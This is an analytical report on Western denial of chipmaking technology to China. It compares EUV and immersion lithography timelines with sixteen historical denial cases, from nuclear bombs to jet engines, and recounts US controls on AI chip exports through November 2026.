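Commercial development of EUV began in 1997 with an industry consortium, which ASML joined in 1999. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006 and a fuller prototype in 2010, but chipmakers did not use its machines for commercial production until 2019. Even the leader therefore needed 13 years to go from demonstration machines to commercial production.

The light source was one of the difficulties. ASML first tried liquid xenon, but its machines now fire a laser at droplets of tin, which turn into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the newsletter The Substrate. Some suppliers, such as the German optics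 maker Zeiss, were world leaders before the work on EUV began.

ASML's customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung also invested in the company to keep EUV development going through more than a decade without commercial production. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon had dominated lithography for years but never made EUV work commercially.

ASML's contracts also bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to other firms. The company bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013 and owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics. The chokepoint therefore includes the suppliers' know-how as well as the finished machine.

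### Seven years without EUV

In 2019 the lithography machine that ASML planned to ship to China contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

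In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was reportedly worried that EUV technology had reached China anyway. ASML denied having shipped any EUV system there, or any component specifically designed for one (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). A delivery would be hard to hide, because each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs long installation and regular service, though Chinese engineers have bought some smaller parts second-hand. The evidence therefore supports counting EUV as an unfinished case that has lasted about seven years so far.

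### Immersion machines, stockpiles and the MATCH Act

Controls on immersion DUV have no comparable start date, because governments restricted the machines one model at a time. The Dutch government began controlling the top models in 2023. Since September 2024 it has also required export licences for two older ones, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which Washington had previously controlled, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. When Low and colleagues wrote in June 2026, Chinese chipmakers could still buy a version of the 1980i, which can make 7 nm chips.

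China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. By one estimate reported by the Hindustan Times, its factories now have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023, so more than half arrived after the Dutch began restricting sales. Some of the buying was stockpiling. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

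The MATCH Act, which members of both US parties introduced in April 2026, would close much of this gap. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would restrict the foreign machines itself. The Senate version covers every immersion DUV system.

By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one. If the president signed it at the end of December, the deadline for allies would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the extension.

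Earlier drafts would in effect have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this provision, and the December version requires ASML to get American permission. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories' yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. For a buyer with three years' stock, losing service would matter sooner than losing new machines.

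On a visit to Beijing in November, Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said his government was focused on making sure that the bill would not pass (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The dispute resembles the one over the Soviet gas pipeline in the 1980s, when European governments told their firms to ignore American orders. Washington has more leverage this time because ASML's machines contain American technology, but it is again pressing a supplier that has its own reasons to sell.

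### What China has built so far

Chinese firms have been trying to make DUV machines since 2002, when Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded for that purpose. SMEE built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but had not sold the machine commercially by mid-2026. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs".

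A newer firm, Yuliangsheng, with ties to the electronics company Huawei, has moved faster. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine for 28 nm chips since September 2025. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and begun producing immersion machines, with plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times).

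DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. But a summary on Slashdot mentioned delays at local suppliers and said that critical parts still come from Japan. By comparison, ASML makes 130 machines a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project had built a prototype EUV machine. A team that included former ASML employees finished it in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Envisioning's *Domestic Chip Lithography Prototype*. The prototype uses parts from older ASML machines and can produce some EUV light, but it has not made any chips. The Korea Herald reported an ambition to begin mass production by 2028.

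In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company says that 90 per cent of the source's components are Chinese (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*) and that it can bring the source to market in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, says the output is far below what commercial chipmaking needs.

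The boldest claim about production comes from SMEE, which said in November 2026 that its dry machines had processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. Dry machines use older, longer wavelengths than immersion ones. The state newspaper Global Times reported the claim in *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, without independent confirmation.

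| Reported | Event | Which count it ends |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | SMIC tests a Chinese immersion machine for 28 nm chips | First demonstration of immersion DUV, if the reports are right |
| December 2025 | A prototype produces EUV light but no chips | None |
| July 2026 | Aishengna starts producing immersion machines | None until chipmakers rely on them for commercial chips |
| October 2026 | Langdao Silex shows a 15-watt EUV light source | None, since a light source is only one component |
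| November 2026 | SMEE says its dry machines run on production lines | Dependable production of older dry machines, if true |

ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, about 21 years before the first Chinese demonstration. Programme time was 23 years counting from SMEE's founding, or about three counting from Yuliangsheng's in 2022. Denial can explain little of ASML's 21-year lead, because Chinese chipmakers could buy its immersion machines for most of that time. As with jet engines, the supply of better foreign machines gave Chinese factories little reason to use domestic ones.

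### What the forecasters were forecasting

Much of the disagreement over when China will catch up comes from forecasters using different milestones. In 2021 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, surveyed seven experts about when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. An industry can be competitive in older machines, or in price, without making an EUV machine, so a date from this survey could refer to any of several events.

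The forecasting site Metaculus asks when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine. One working prototype might count, many years before a factory could use such machines in quantity. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's questions are also sensitive to wording, according to Low and colleagues. One participant there wrote in 2024 that Donald Trump, if elected, might let China buy a prohibited machine. Such a forecast combines a guess about engineering with a guess about politics.

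ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If Chinese firms advanced at ASML's own pace, they would reach its 2024 position between 2034 and 2039, but they could go faster or slower. ASML also has an interest in the debate, because it argues that further restrictions would speed up Chinese competitors.

UBS analysts expect China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but think it is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They cite a surge in Chinese patents as a sign of progress. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that China could build a one-off EUV machine, but probably not one capable of high-volume manufacturing within ten years.

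| Forecaster | Basis | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | Executive's judgement | China reaches ASML's 2024 position, if it keeps ASML's pace | 2034 to 2039 |
| Dylan Patel, chip analyst, March 2026 | Analyst's judgement | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones | By 2030 |
| Ahn Jin-ho, April 2026 | Specialist's judgement | EUV machines for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before 2036 |
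| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | ASML's history | Large-scale commercial 7 nm production with Chinese immersion machines | Mid-2030s |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | ASML's history | Large-scale commercial 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines | Late 2030s |
| UBS, September 2026 | Analysts' judgement, patents | High-volume production of immersion machines | 2028 to 2031 |
| UBS, September 2026 | Analysts' judgement | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |

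Several of these forecasts could all be right. China might produce many immersion machines for 28 nm chips by 2030 and still need until 2035 to make 7 nm chips with them at scale. Patel's EUV forecast is also compatible with a long wait before commercial use, because ASML's own machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

### Using ASML's history as a timetable

Low and colleagues use two methods. In the industry method, they measure how long the world's chip industry took to go from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and add that time to the date China started. In the product method, they match the best Chinese machine to an old ASML one and add the time that ASML and its customers took from there.

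| Technology and method | Time taken | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry | 30 years, first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, industry | 27 years, ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to the same chips | 2011, SMEE's first similar machine | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product | 8 years, ASML's 2007 machines to one capable of 7 nm (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
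| Immersion DUV, product | 11 years, the same machines to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years, consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2015, Chinese industrial plan names EUV as a goal | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years | 2021, serious Chinese effort begins | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 years, ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2025, Chinese prototype | 2037 |
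| EUV, product | 14 years, ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to the same chips | 2025 | 2039 |

The midpoints are 2035 and 2034.5 for immersion DUV, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. The forecast is useful because it defines exactly which event it predicts. Readers can also check every step, which they can't do with the judgements of executives and bank analysts.

The ranges understate the uncertainty. They account for uncertainty about start dates and about which machines match, but not about how fast Chinese firms will work. If Chinese firms worked twice as fast as ASML from 2025, the product method would give 2029 to 2031 for immersion DUV and 2031 to 2032 for EUV. At half ASML's speed, it would give 2041 to 2047 for immersion DUV and 2049 to 2053 for EUV. It is unclear from history which speed is more likely. The Soviet Union took only slightly longer than the United States to build an atomic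 bomb, but about twice as long to get from a decision to a two-stage hydrogen bomb.

The method also has the same sampling problem as the famous cases of denial. ASML is the only firm that has sold EUV machines, so its record shows how long success took but not how likely a firm is to fail. Nikon and Canon both tried, with decades of experience, and never sold one.

In June 1947, American intelligence analysts in effect used the product method when they forecast the Soviet bomb from the Manhattan Project's timetable. The timetable was nearly right, but they had misjudged how much progress the Soviets had made. Outsiders could make the same mistake about Chinese lithography, which is also secret. In June 2026, Low and colleagues named SMEE and Yuliangsheng as the two major firms. Five weeks later, Reuters reported that the company leading production was Aishengna, which had existed since August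 2023.

### Testing the forecast against the July news

Low and colleagues put immersion DUV in the mid-2030s, but their forecast was for large-scale 7 nm production. They already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming to mass-produce a 28 nm machine in 2027, and they expected it to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009. Aishengna's machines therefore do not refute the forecast.

After the 1950i, ASML took six years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took nine to make 7 nm chips commercially. If the machines Aishengna is building in 2026 already match the 1950i, adding those times to 2026 gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than the original range of 2033 to 2036.

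However, a UBS analyst placed China at "a similar stage to ASML in 2004", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. The headline applies the comparison to EUV, but the article applies it to lithography machines in general. If it is applied to immersion DUV in 2026, the forecast becomes 2037 to 2040. The July news therefore changes the forecast by a year, compared with about five years for the disagreement over China's present stage.

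Reports from inside chip factories could narrow that gap. JP Morgan's analysts wrote in July that making a handful of machines is different from making machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Low and colleagues likewise advise paying less attention to announcements than to whether SMIC puts many Chinese machines into its production lines. By that standard the July reports are mildly encouraging for China, because the planned buyers include SMIC, CXMT and another large chipmaker, Hua Hong. None of the three has confirmed the reports, and qualifying the machines could take many months.

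### Reasons to expect earlier or later dates

China could develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked. Its engineers can start with tin droplets instead of xenon, and decades of published research describe the basic method. They can also take apart the DUV machines they already have. About 100 recent graduates are reverse-engineering components for the state EUV project, and they receive bonuses for successfully reassembling them.

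Experienced people may help more than documents. Sources in the EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. CSET's experts had rated skilled people as China's most important shortage in chipmaking equipment, ahead of money and blueprints. Similarly, drawings and even finished jet engines did not supply the makers' know-how.

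Chinese firms also have a more certain market than ASML had. The third phase of the state's Big Fund for semiconductors has $48 billion to invest and explicitly targets lithography, whereas ASML's suppliers had to bet that customers would eventually want EUV. Low and colleagues add that AI systems could speed up software and simulation, though they treat the size of the effect as a major uncertainty. They are more sceptical of an early-stage Chinese plan to make EUV light with a particle accelerator.

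There are reasons to expect later dates even after a Chinese machine works. ASML improved its machines alongside TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which were already at the frontier. SMIC is younger and smaller, and its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a fault in a wafer. As long as SMIC can use an ASML machine, each wafer it processes on a Chinese one instead will probably yield fewer good chips. The state can order SMIC to accept that loss, but Low and colleagues found little evidence of how much testing it had done.

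China's suppliers are another weakness. Chinese producers have less than 1 per cent of the market for DUV photoresists and have barely begun research on EUV photoresists. If a Chinese machine needed Japanese photoresist, the chokepoint would remain, but Japan would hold it instead of the Netherlands. Existing controls on other chipmaking equipment may also leave China without a factory in which to test an EUV machine at 5 nm.

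For EUV, these obstacles seem to outweigh the shortcuts, because most of the shortcuts help to build a prototype, and ASML needed another 13 years after it built its own. For immersion DUV, the two are more evenly matched. China has working machines to copy, experienced users and a smaller step to take, so a date in the early 2030s would not be surprising.

### What the ban has delayed

The EUV ban has probably delayed Chinese chipmakers but sped up Chinese toolmakers. One chipmaker had a machine on order in 2019 and could have been using EUV within a few years, so the ban accounts for nearly all of its wait since then. If the ban lasts until China can make 5 nm chips at scale with its own EUV machines, which is forecast for 2037 to 2044, it will have lasted 18 to 25 years.

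The restrictions may have helped Chinese toolmakers succeed sooner. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would accelerate Chinese development of competing technology. He has a commercial reason to argue this, but local suppliers' share of chipmaking-equipment sales in China did rise from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to estimates by the broker Bernstein cited by the Hindustan Times. Most of that growth must have come from equipment other than lithography machines, since Chinese firms sold so few of those.

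A servicing ban could have given them another push. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks that if ASML had to stop maintaining its machines in China, Aishengna would probably take them over, and could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. Under the softened bill, whether this happens would depend on how many service licences Washington refuses.

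## Which features went with lasting denial

A Chinese immersion lithography machine was on trial in a chip factory two years after the Dutch government began controlling exports of the best foreign ones. India took 20 years to fly the kind of rocket engine Russia had refused to teach it to make. We have to time such cases in the same way to see which features distinguish them.

### Sixteen cases on one clock

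In the table below, the count starts in the first year when a country was trying to get an item and suppliers were refusing it. For immersion lithography machines, the count starts in 2023, when suppliers began refusing them, although Chinese firms had worked on lithography machines since 2002. A plus sign marks a count that had not ended when the country gave up or, for current cases, by 2026. The industry column is a rough judgement of what the country could make when the count started.

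| Item and country denied | Industry | Clock starts | Years to first demonstration | Years to dependable production | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | strong | 1945 | 4 | 8 | ended |
| Atomic bomb, Britain | strong | 1947 | 6 | no date | ended |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, Soviet Union | strong | 1950 | 6 | no date | ended |
| Atomic bomb, China | weak | 1960 | 4 | no date | ended |
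| Centrifuges, Pakistan | weak | 1975 | 8 at most | 8 | ended |
| Centrifuges, Iran | medium | about 1985 | 18 at most | no date | ended |
| Centrifuges, Libya | weak | about 1987 | 16+ | 16+ | abandoned |
| Long-range missile, Argentina | medium | 1987 | 3+ | 3+ | abandoned |
| Long-range missile, North Korea | weak | 1987 | 6 | no date | ended |
| Long-range missile, Iran | medium | 1987 | 11 | no date | ended |
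| Supercomputer, India | medium | 1987 | 4 | no date | ended |
| WS-10 fighter engine, China | medium | 1989 | 23 at most | 30 | ended |
| Cryogenic rocket engine, India | medium | 1993 | 20 | no date | ended |
| WS-15 fighter engine, China | medium | about 1997 | 25 | 29+ | production unproven |
| EUV lithography, China | strong | 2019 | 7+ | 7+ | still holds |
| Immersion DUV lithography, China | strong | 2023 | 2 | 3+ | production unproven |

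Soviet microchips, commercial satellites and encryption software are missing because they have no clear start and end dates. The missiles that India and Pakistan tested in 1988 and 1989 are also missing, because their engineers must have started work before the missile cartel existed.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which counts an unfinished case for as long as it lasted, gives a median of 8 years to first demonstration. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 6 to 20 years, and even this assumes that the cases are a random sample. The median for dependable production is 30 years, but only eight cases have a production date or a known minimum time to production.

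| What we change | Median in years |
|---|---|
| First demonstration, all 16 cases | 8 |
| Leave out Pakistan's centrifuges | 11 |
| Assume Pakistan first enriched uranium within 6 years | 6 |
| Leave out both Chinese fighter engines | 6 |
| Count immersion DUV from 2002 | 11 |
| Start every clock when the country's own programme began | about 13 |
| Add the ten bomb projects begun since 1970 | 18 |
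| Dependable production, eight cases | 30 |
| Dependable production without the WS-10 | 8 |

The case of Pakistan's centrifuges can by itself move the median from 6 to 11 years. The table lists it at 8 years, which is only an upper limit on the time to first demonstration.

Adding the ten later bomb projects from Hymans's list more than doubles the median, mainly because several of those countries gave up or were still trying after many years. But suppliers were barely enforcing their controls when many of those projects ran, and adding them would count Pakistan, Iran and Libya twice. The production median depends even more on a single case, the WS-10 engine, without which it drops from 30 years to 8.

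### Seven features

Six of the seven features that might explain these differences mainly concern the item and its suppliers. The seventh, the rival's industrial strength, is in the first table.

| Item | Needs much know-how | Every main supplier refused | Needed in numbers or high quality | Needs parts and service | Another technical route exists | Large civilian market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
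| Atomic bomb | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Hydrogen bomb | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Centrifuges | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Long-range missiles | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Supercomputers | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fighter engines | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cryogenic engine | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Immersion DUV | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
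| EUV | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Median years to first demonstration if yes** | 20 | 6 | 18 | 23 | 6 | 4 |
| **Median if no** | 6 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 8 |

The median wait was longer for items that needed know-how, volume or regular service, and for items without a substitute, but much of the difference comes from the three longest waits, for two Chinese fighter engines and India's cryogenic engine. Without these three, the median is the same for items with and without a substitute, and it is shorter for items that need service than for those that don't. The median for items that needed know-how falls to 11 years, against 6 for those that didn't. The gap for volume is still 18 years against 6, but only because of Iran's centrifuges.

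**Know-how** is the most convincing of the seven features because the engine histories show how it caused delay. Even with the drawings or a finished engine, engineers needed years of testing and foundry practice. In an article for CEPA, James Lewis, who thinks most American controls fail, names designs for military jet engine components among the few successes.

Technologies that depend on know-how do not always take long to acquire, though. North Korea tested a medium-range missile six years after the cartel formed. Iran, by contrast, took up to 18 years with centrifuges, even though it had Khan's designs and sample machines.

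People can also carry know-how across borders. According to NEI Magazine, some analysts think German scientists sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by five to ten years. That estimate seems too high for the first bomb, since Soviet engineers tested one four years after their crash programme began.

**Suppliers.** Denial held for a shorter median time when every main supplier refused to sell, which is the opposite of what we would expect. This is probably because suppliers agreed most fully about nuclear weapons, and the countries that wanted those would accept almost any hardship to get them. Comparisons between countries that wanted the same item fit expectations better. North Korea and Iran had suppliers outside the missile cartel and succeeded, while Argentina depended on European firms inside it and gave up. These countries also differed in other ways, such as Argentina's need for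 American credit.

**Volume and quality.** The volume and quality a country needs mostly determine whether denial ends with the first success or only with reliable production. Denial of the bomb effectively ended with a first test after four to six years, but the WS-10 fighter engine took about seven more years to become reliable after it entered service. India's cryogenic engine is the exception, because India needed only a few but still took 20 years to fly one successfully.

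**Parts and service.** No case in the table shows what happens when a supplier stops servicing machines that a rival already has. The closest is Pakistan, whose weapons programme still depended on imported spare parts in 2006 but kept finding people to sell them.

**Other routes.** India built a supercomputer by linking many smaller processors, and Pakistan could have chosen a simpler centrifuge. A substitute can also make a ban matter less without ending it. China has had no EUV machine for seven years, but SMIC makes 7 nm chips on older machines, so saying the ban "still holds" exaggerates what it has achieved.

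Rare earths are an example from outside the table, this time with China as the supplier. Goswami writes that after China restricted exports to Japan in 2010, Japanese firms developed recycling and alternative materials and reduced their dependence in five years. Elsewhere in the same paper he says the effort took a decade, so it is uncertain how long it took.

Denial held for a median of 6 years against countries with strong industry, 18 years against those with medium industry, and 6 years against those with weak industry. The weak countries that succeeded quickly had a lot of help. The Soviet Union trained China's bomb-makers before withdrawing its support, and Khan brought Pakistan stolen designs. The medium group contains all three engine cases, so its long median may reflect how hard the engines were to make.

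Funding also mattered, but its effect is hard to measure. Design World described Chinese engine research as "disjointed and under-funded" when Beijing was considering a 100 billion yuan plan, about $16 billion at the time. Low spending in earlier years may therefore explain part of the long wait for Chinese engines. But even after heavy spending from 2010 to 2015, China's combat engine needed another decade to reach production aircraft.

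**Civilian demand.** Gallagher and colleagues argue that a large commercial market attracts private investment and makes controls harder to design. This fits supercomputers well, because ordinary desktop chips overtook the licence limit within years. It doesn't fit airliner engines, which have a huge civilian market, yet China still had no certified commercial jet engine in flight, according to a January 2026 analysis on The Republic of Agora (2026). EUV machines also have only one maker, despite the demand for the chips they print. Civilian demand seems to spread a technology only when many firms can already make it.

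### How much sixteen cases can show

The three longest waits all involved items that need know-how. If we shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels for know-how at random among the 16 cases, the three longest would all get a "yes" one time in ten. That would be weak evidence even if know-how were the only feature tested, and we tested seven. Anyone who codes these features today also knows how each case ended. Hymans had the same problem when he judged how well countries managed their bomb projects.

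The cases also overlap, with five of the 16 involving China and seven involving nuclear technology. Six yes-or-no features and three levels of industry allow 192 combinations, of which 16 cases can cover at most 16. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how many years any feature adds.

A single case can still refute a claim that is supposed to hold every time. One country overcoming a united supplier group in four years is enough to show that united suppliers do not guarantee a long delay. One 25-year wait shows that denial does not always fail quickly, whatever caused the wait.

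### Two published frameworks

Goswami, of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, sorts denial efforts by whether the countries imposing the ban control the supply chain and whether they cooperate with one another.

| | Close cooperation | Little cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong control of supply** | "Iron Gate": most effective (nuclear technology) | "Fragile Bloc": moderately effective (supercomputers for India) |
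| **Weak control of supply** | "Paper Wall": limited effect (biotechnology) | "Hollow Threat": minimal effect (encryption) |

Goswami puts nuclear technology in the strongest cell, the Iron Gate, and his appendix puts the missile and space controls on India there too. If we follow him and add EUV, that cell holds 12 of our 16 cases. The completed ones took 4 to 20 years, and the median for all 12 is 8 years, the same as for the whole table. The other four cases are in the next cell and include both the shortest wait, 2 years, and the longest, 25. The grid therefore does not predict how long denial lasted in these cases.

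The grid is also hard to apply. Goswami first places the American chip controls among the fragile regimes because allied cooperation is "not very smooth". Later he writes that they initially seem to belong in the strongest cell. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they lead to different forecasts.

Goswami's second grid sorts the target countries by their research ability and their access to other partners. India's space programme scores highest on both, so he gives it "maximum resilience", while he gives Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes only "limited resilience". But Pakistan had a bomb-scale centrifuge plant after 8 years, and India needed 20 years to fly its engine. Goswami could reply that he is measuring independence, and India learned to make things for itself while Pakistan stayed dependent. That is a fair defence, but it means his grid doesn't measure how long denial lasted.

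Neither grid includes how hard the item is to make. Goswami writes that controls work better on technologies that are hard to reverse-engineer, and the engine cases support this. A third axis for difficulty might have sorted the cases better than the two he chose.

He also argues that denial works better for slow-changing technologies, such as nuclear ones, than for fast-changing ones. Kemp, quoted by Nextgov, argues that slow change weakens denial. Nuclear weapons technology has stood still while countries' abilities have grown, so each decade more of them can make the weapons. Fast change can also hurt imitators. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the historian Chris Miller's argument that Soviet engineers who copied a Western plant found that the technology had moved on by the time they finished.

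These arguments are compatible if we distinguish denying a country a particular item from keeping a lead over it. A country may quickly match any particular computer but never catch up with the newest one, whereas with centrifuges it only needs to catch up once.

In his Stimson Center essay, Ansgar Baums argues more broadly that chokepoints seldom last. He writes that semiconductor managers believe there is more than one way to reach a technical goal and that no "secret sauce" protects a company for long. He also complains that nobody has properly defined "chokepoint".

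Eight of the 16 cases in the table reached a first demonstration within eight years, so Baums is right about many of them. But three took 20 years or more, and EUV has held for seven, which is long given the managers' rule of thumb that secrets don't last. His evidence comes mostly from the chip industry, whose managers compete with firms that already know how to make chips. A rival that starts without that experience may find all the alternative routes hard. Managers of firms that sell to China also have a commercial reason to say that controls don't work.

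### Whether denial speeds up the rival

Goswami and Baums both argue that denial backfires by pushing the rival to build its own industry. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues from earlier American controls that even the possibility of denial led allies and rivals to build alternatives.

China's lithography industry is the best evidence for them. China went 20 years without a domestic DUV machine in commercial chip production, but SMIC was testing one about three years after the American controls of October 2022. Money alone had not produced this result. Baums writes that the state chip fund raised about $20 billion after 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019, with unimpressive results.

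The timing is suggestive but has other explanations. By 2022 Chinese engineers had two decades of practice and many ASML machines to study. Beijing had worried about its dependence on foreign chips since at least 2009, so the controls did not start the effort. Baums partly credits the controls with the crackdown on corruption in the chip industry, but he dates the investigations to the summer of 2022, so the October rules cannot have contributed to them, though earlier sanctions on Huawei may have.

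To judge whether denial speeds a country up, we also need cases in which nobody denied anything.

| Item and buyer | Supply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship, Germany | no embargo | copied in 3 to 5 years |
| Nene jet engine, Soviet Union | sold | copied within a few years |
| Spey jet engine, China | licensed, with machinery | production after about 30 years |
| Chemical plants, Soviet Union | sold | lasting dependence on imports |
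| Immersion DUV machines, China to 2023 | sold, with some limits | no domestic machine in commercial use |

*Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Philip Hanson's study of Soviet chemical plants, which found that the first wave of Western equipment left the factories dependent on more of it. Like the Spey and the DUV machines, this example supports the idea that easy imports can weaken a domestic industry. But Germany and the Soviet jet engine show that a capable buyer with a strong military reason can copy technology quickly even when no one is denying it access.

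The results under denial are just as varied. India built a supercomputer in four years, while Libya failed with centrifuges. Goswami describes North Korea's chip production as decades behind, although the backfire argument implies that sanctions should have forced it to improve.

Denial reliably gives local firms customers for domestic substitutes and governments a reason to fund them. India's space agency, for example, went back to building its own cryogenic stage only after Russia withdrew. Customers and funding do little without engineers and suppliers. They help most when local firms are already close to making the item or can buy the parts elsewhere, as India's supercomputer builders did with British processors.

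Even where local makers of the denied product gain, its buyers usually lose, as China's chipmakers did. This may be a success for a government that wants to limit a rival's output of advanced chips, but it will be a failure for one that wants to hold back the rival's toolmakers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Huawei as a firm that recovered, with its own operating system and a wider range of products, but one strong firm's recovery is little evidence of how weaker firms fared after losing their suppliers.

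The Soviet Union is the largest counterexample to the claim that denial always strengthens the target. CoCom restricted its access to computers and chipmaking equipment for more than 40 years, and it never developed a competitive industry in either. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023) says the controls were critical to the Western victory. A Hoover Institution paper by Levin, Hsu and Cho blames Soviet institutions more than the controls. If that is right, the embargo did little to hold the Soviet Union back, but there is still no sign that it helped these industries develop.

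## AI chips: four years of observation and what the older cases suggest

The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. This case doesn't fit among the sixteen older ones, because the government has several times changed what Chinese companies may buy, and those companies have never been entirely without chips. They use Chinese-made chips, import some foreign ones legally, smuggle others, and rent time on many more in data centres abroad.

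### Four years of reversals

Developers use AI chips to train models and then to run them for users. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The American company Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses their export.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Several steps loosened the controls.

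| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | US bars sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Bar extends to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | US halts sales of Nvidia's H20 to China |
| May 2025 | US says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | US lets H20 sales resume |
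| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to China |
| January 2026 | BIS starts judging H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of chips and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, so the April 2025 halt blocked a chip that earlier rules had allowed. The US government reversed the halt three months later, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

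The H200 is much more capable, though in January 2026 it was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. Until then, BIS had by default denied licenses to export such chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the new conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff as they pass through the country.

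Beijing was then stricter than Washington. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the firms held back after guidance from Chinese officials, and Nvidia had delivered none (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

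In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its data centre revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

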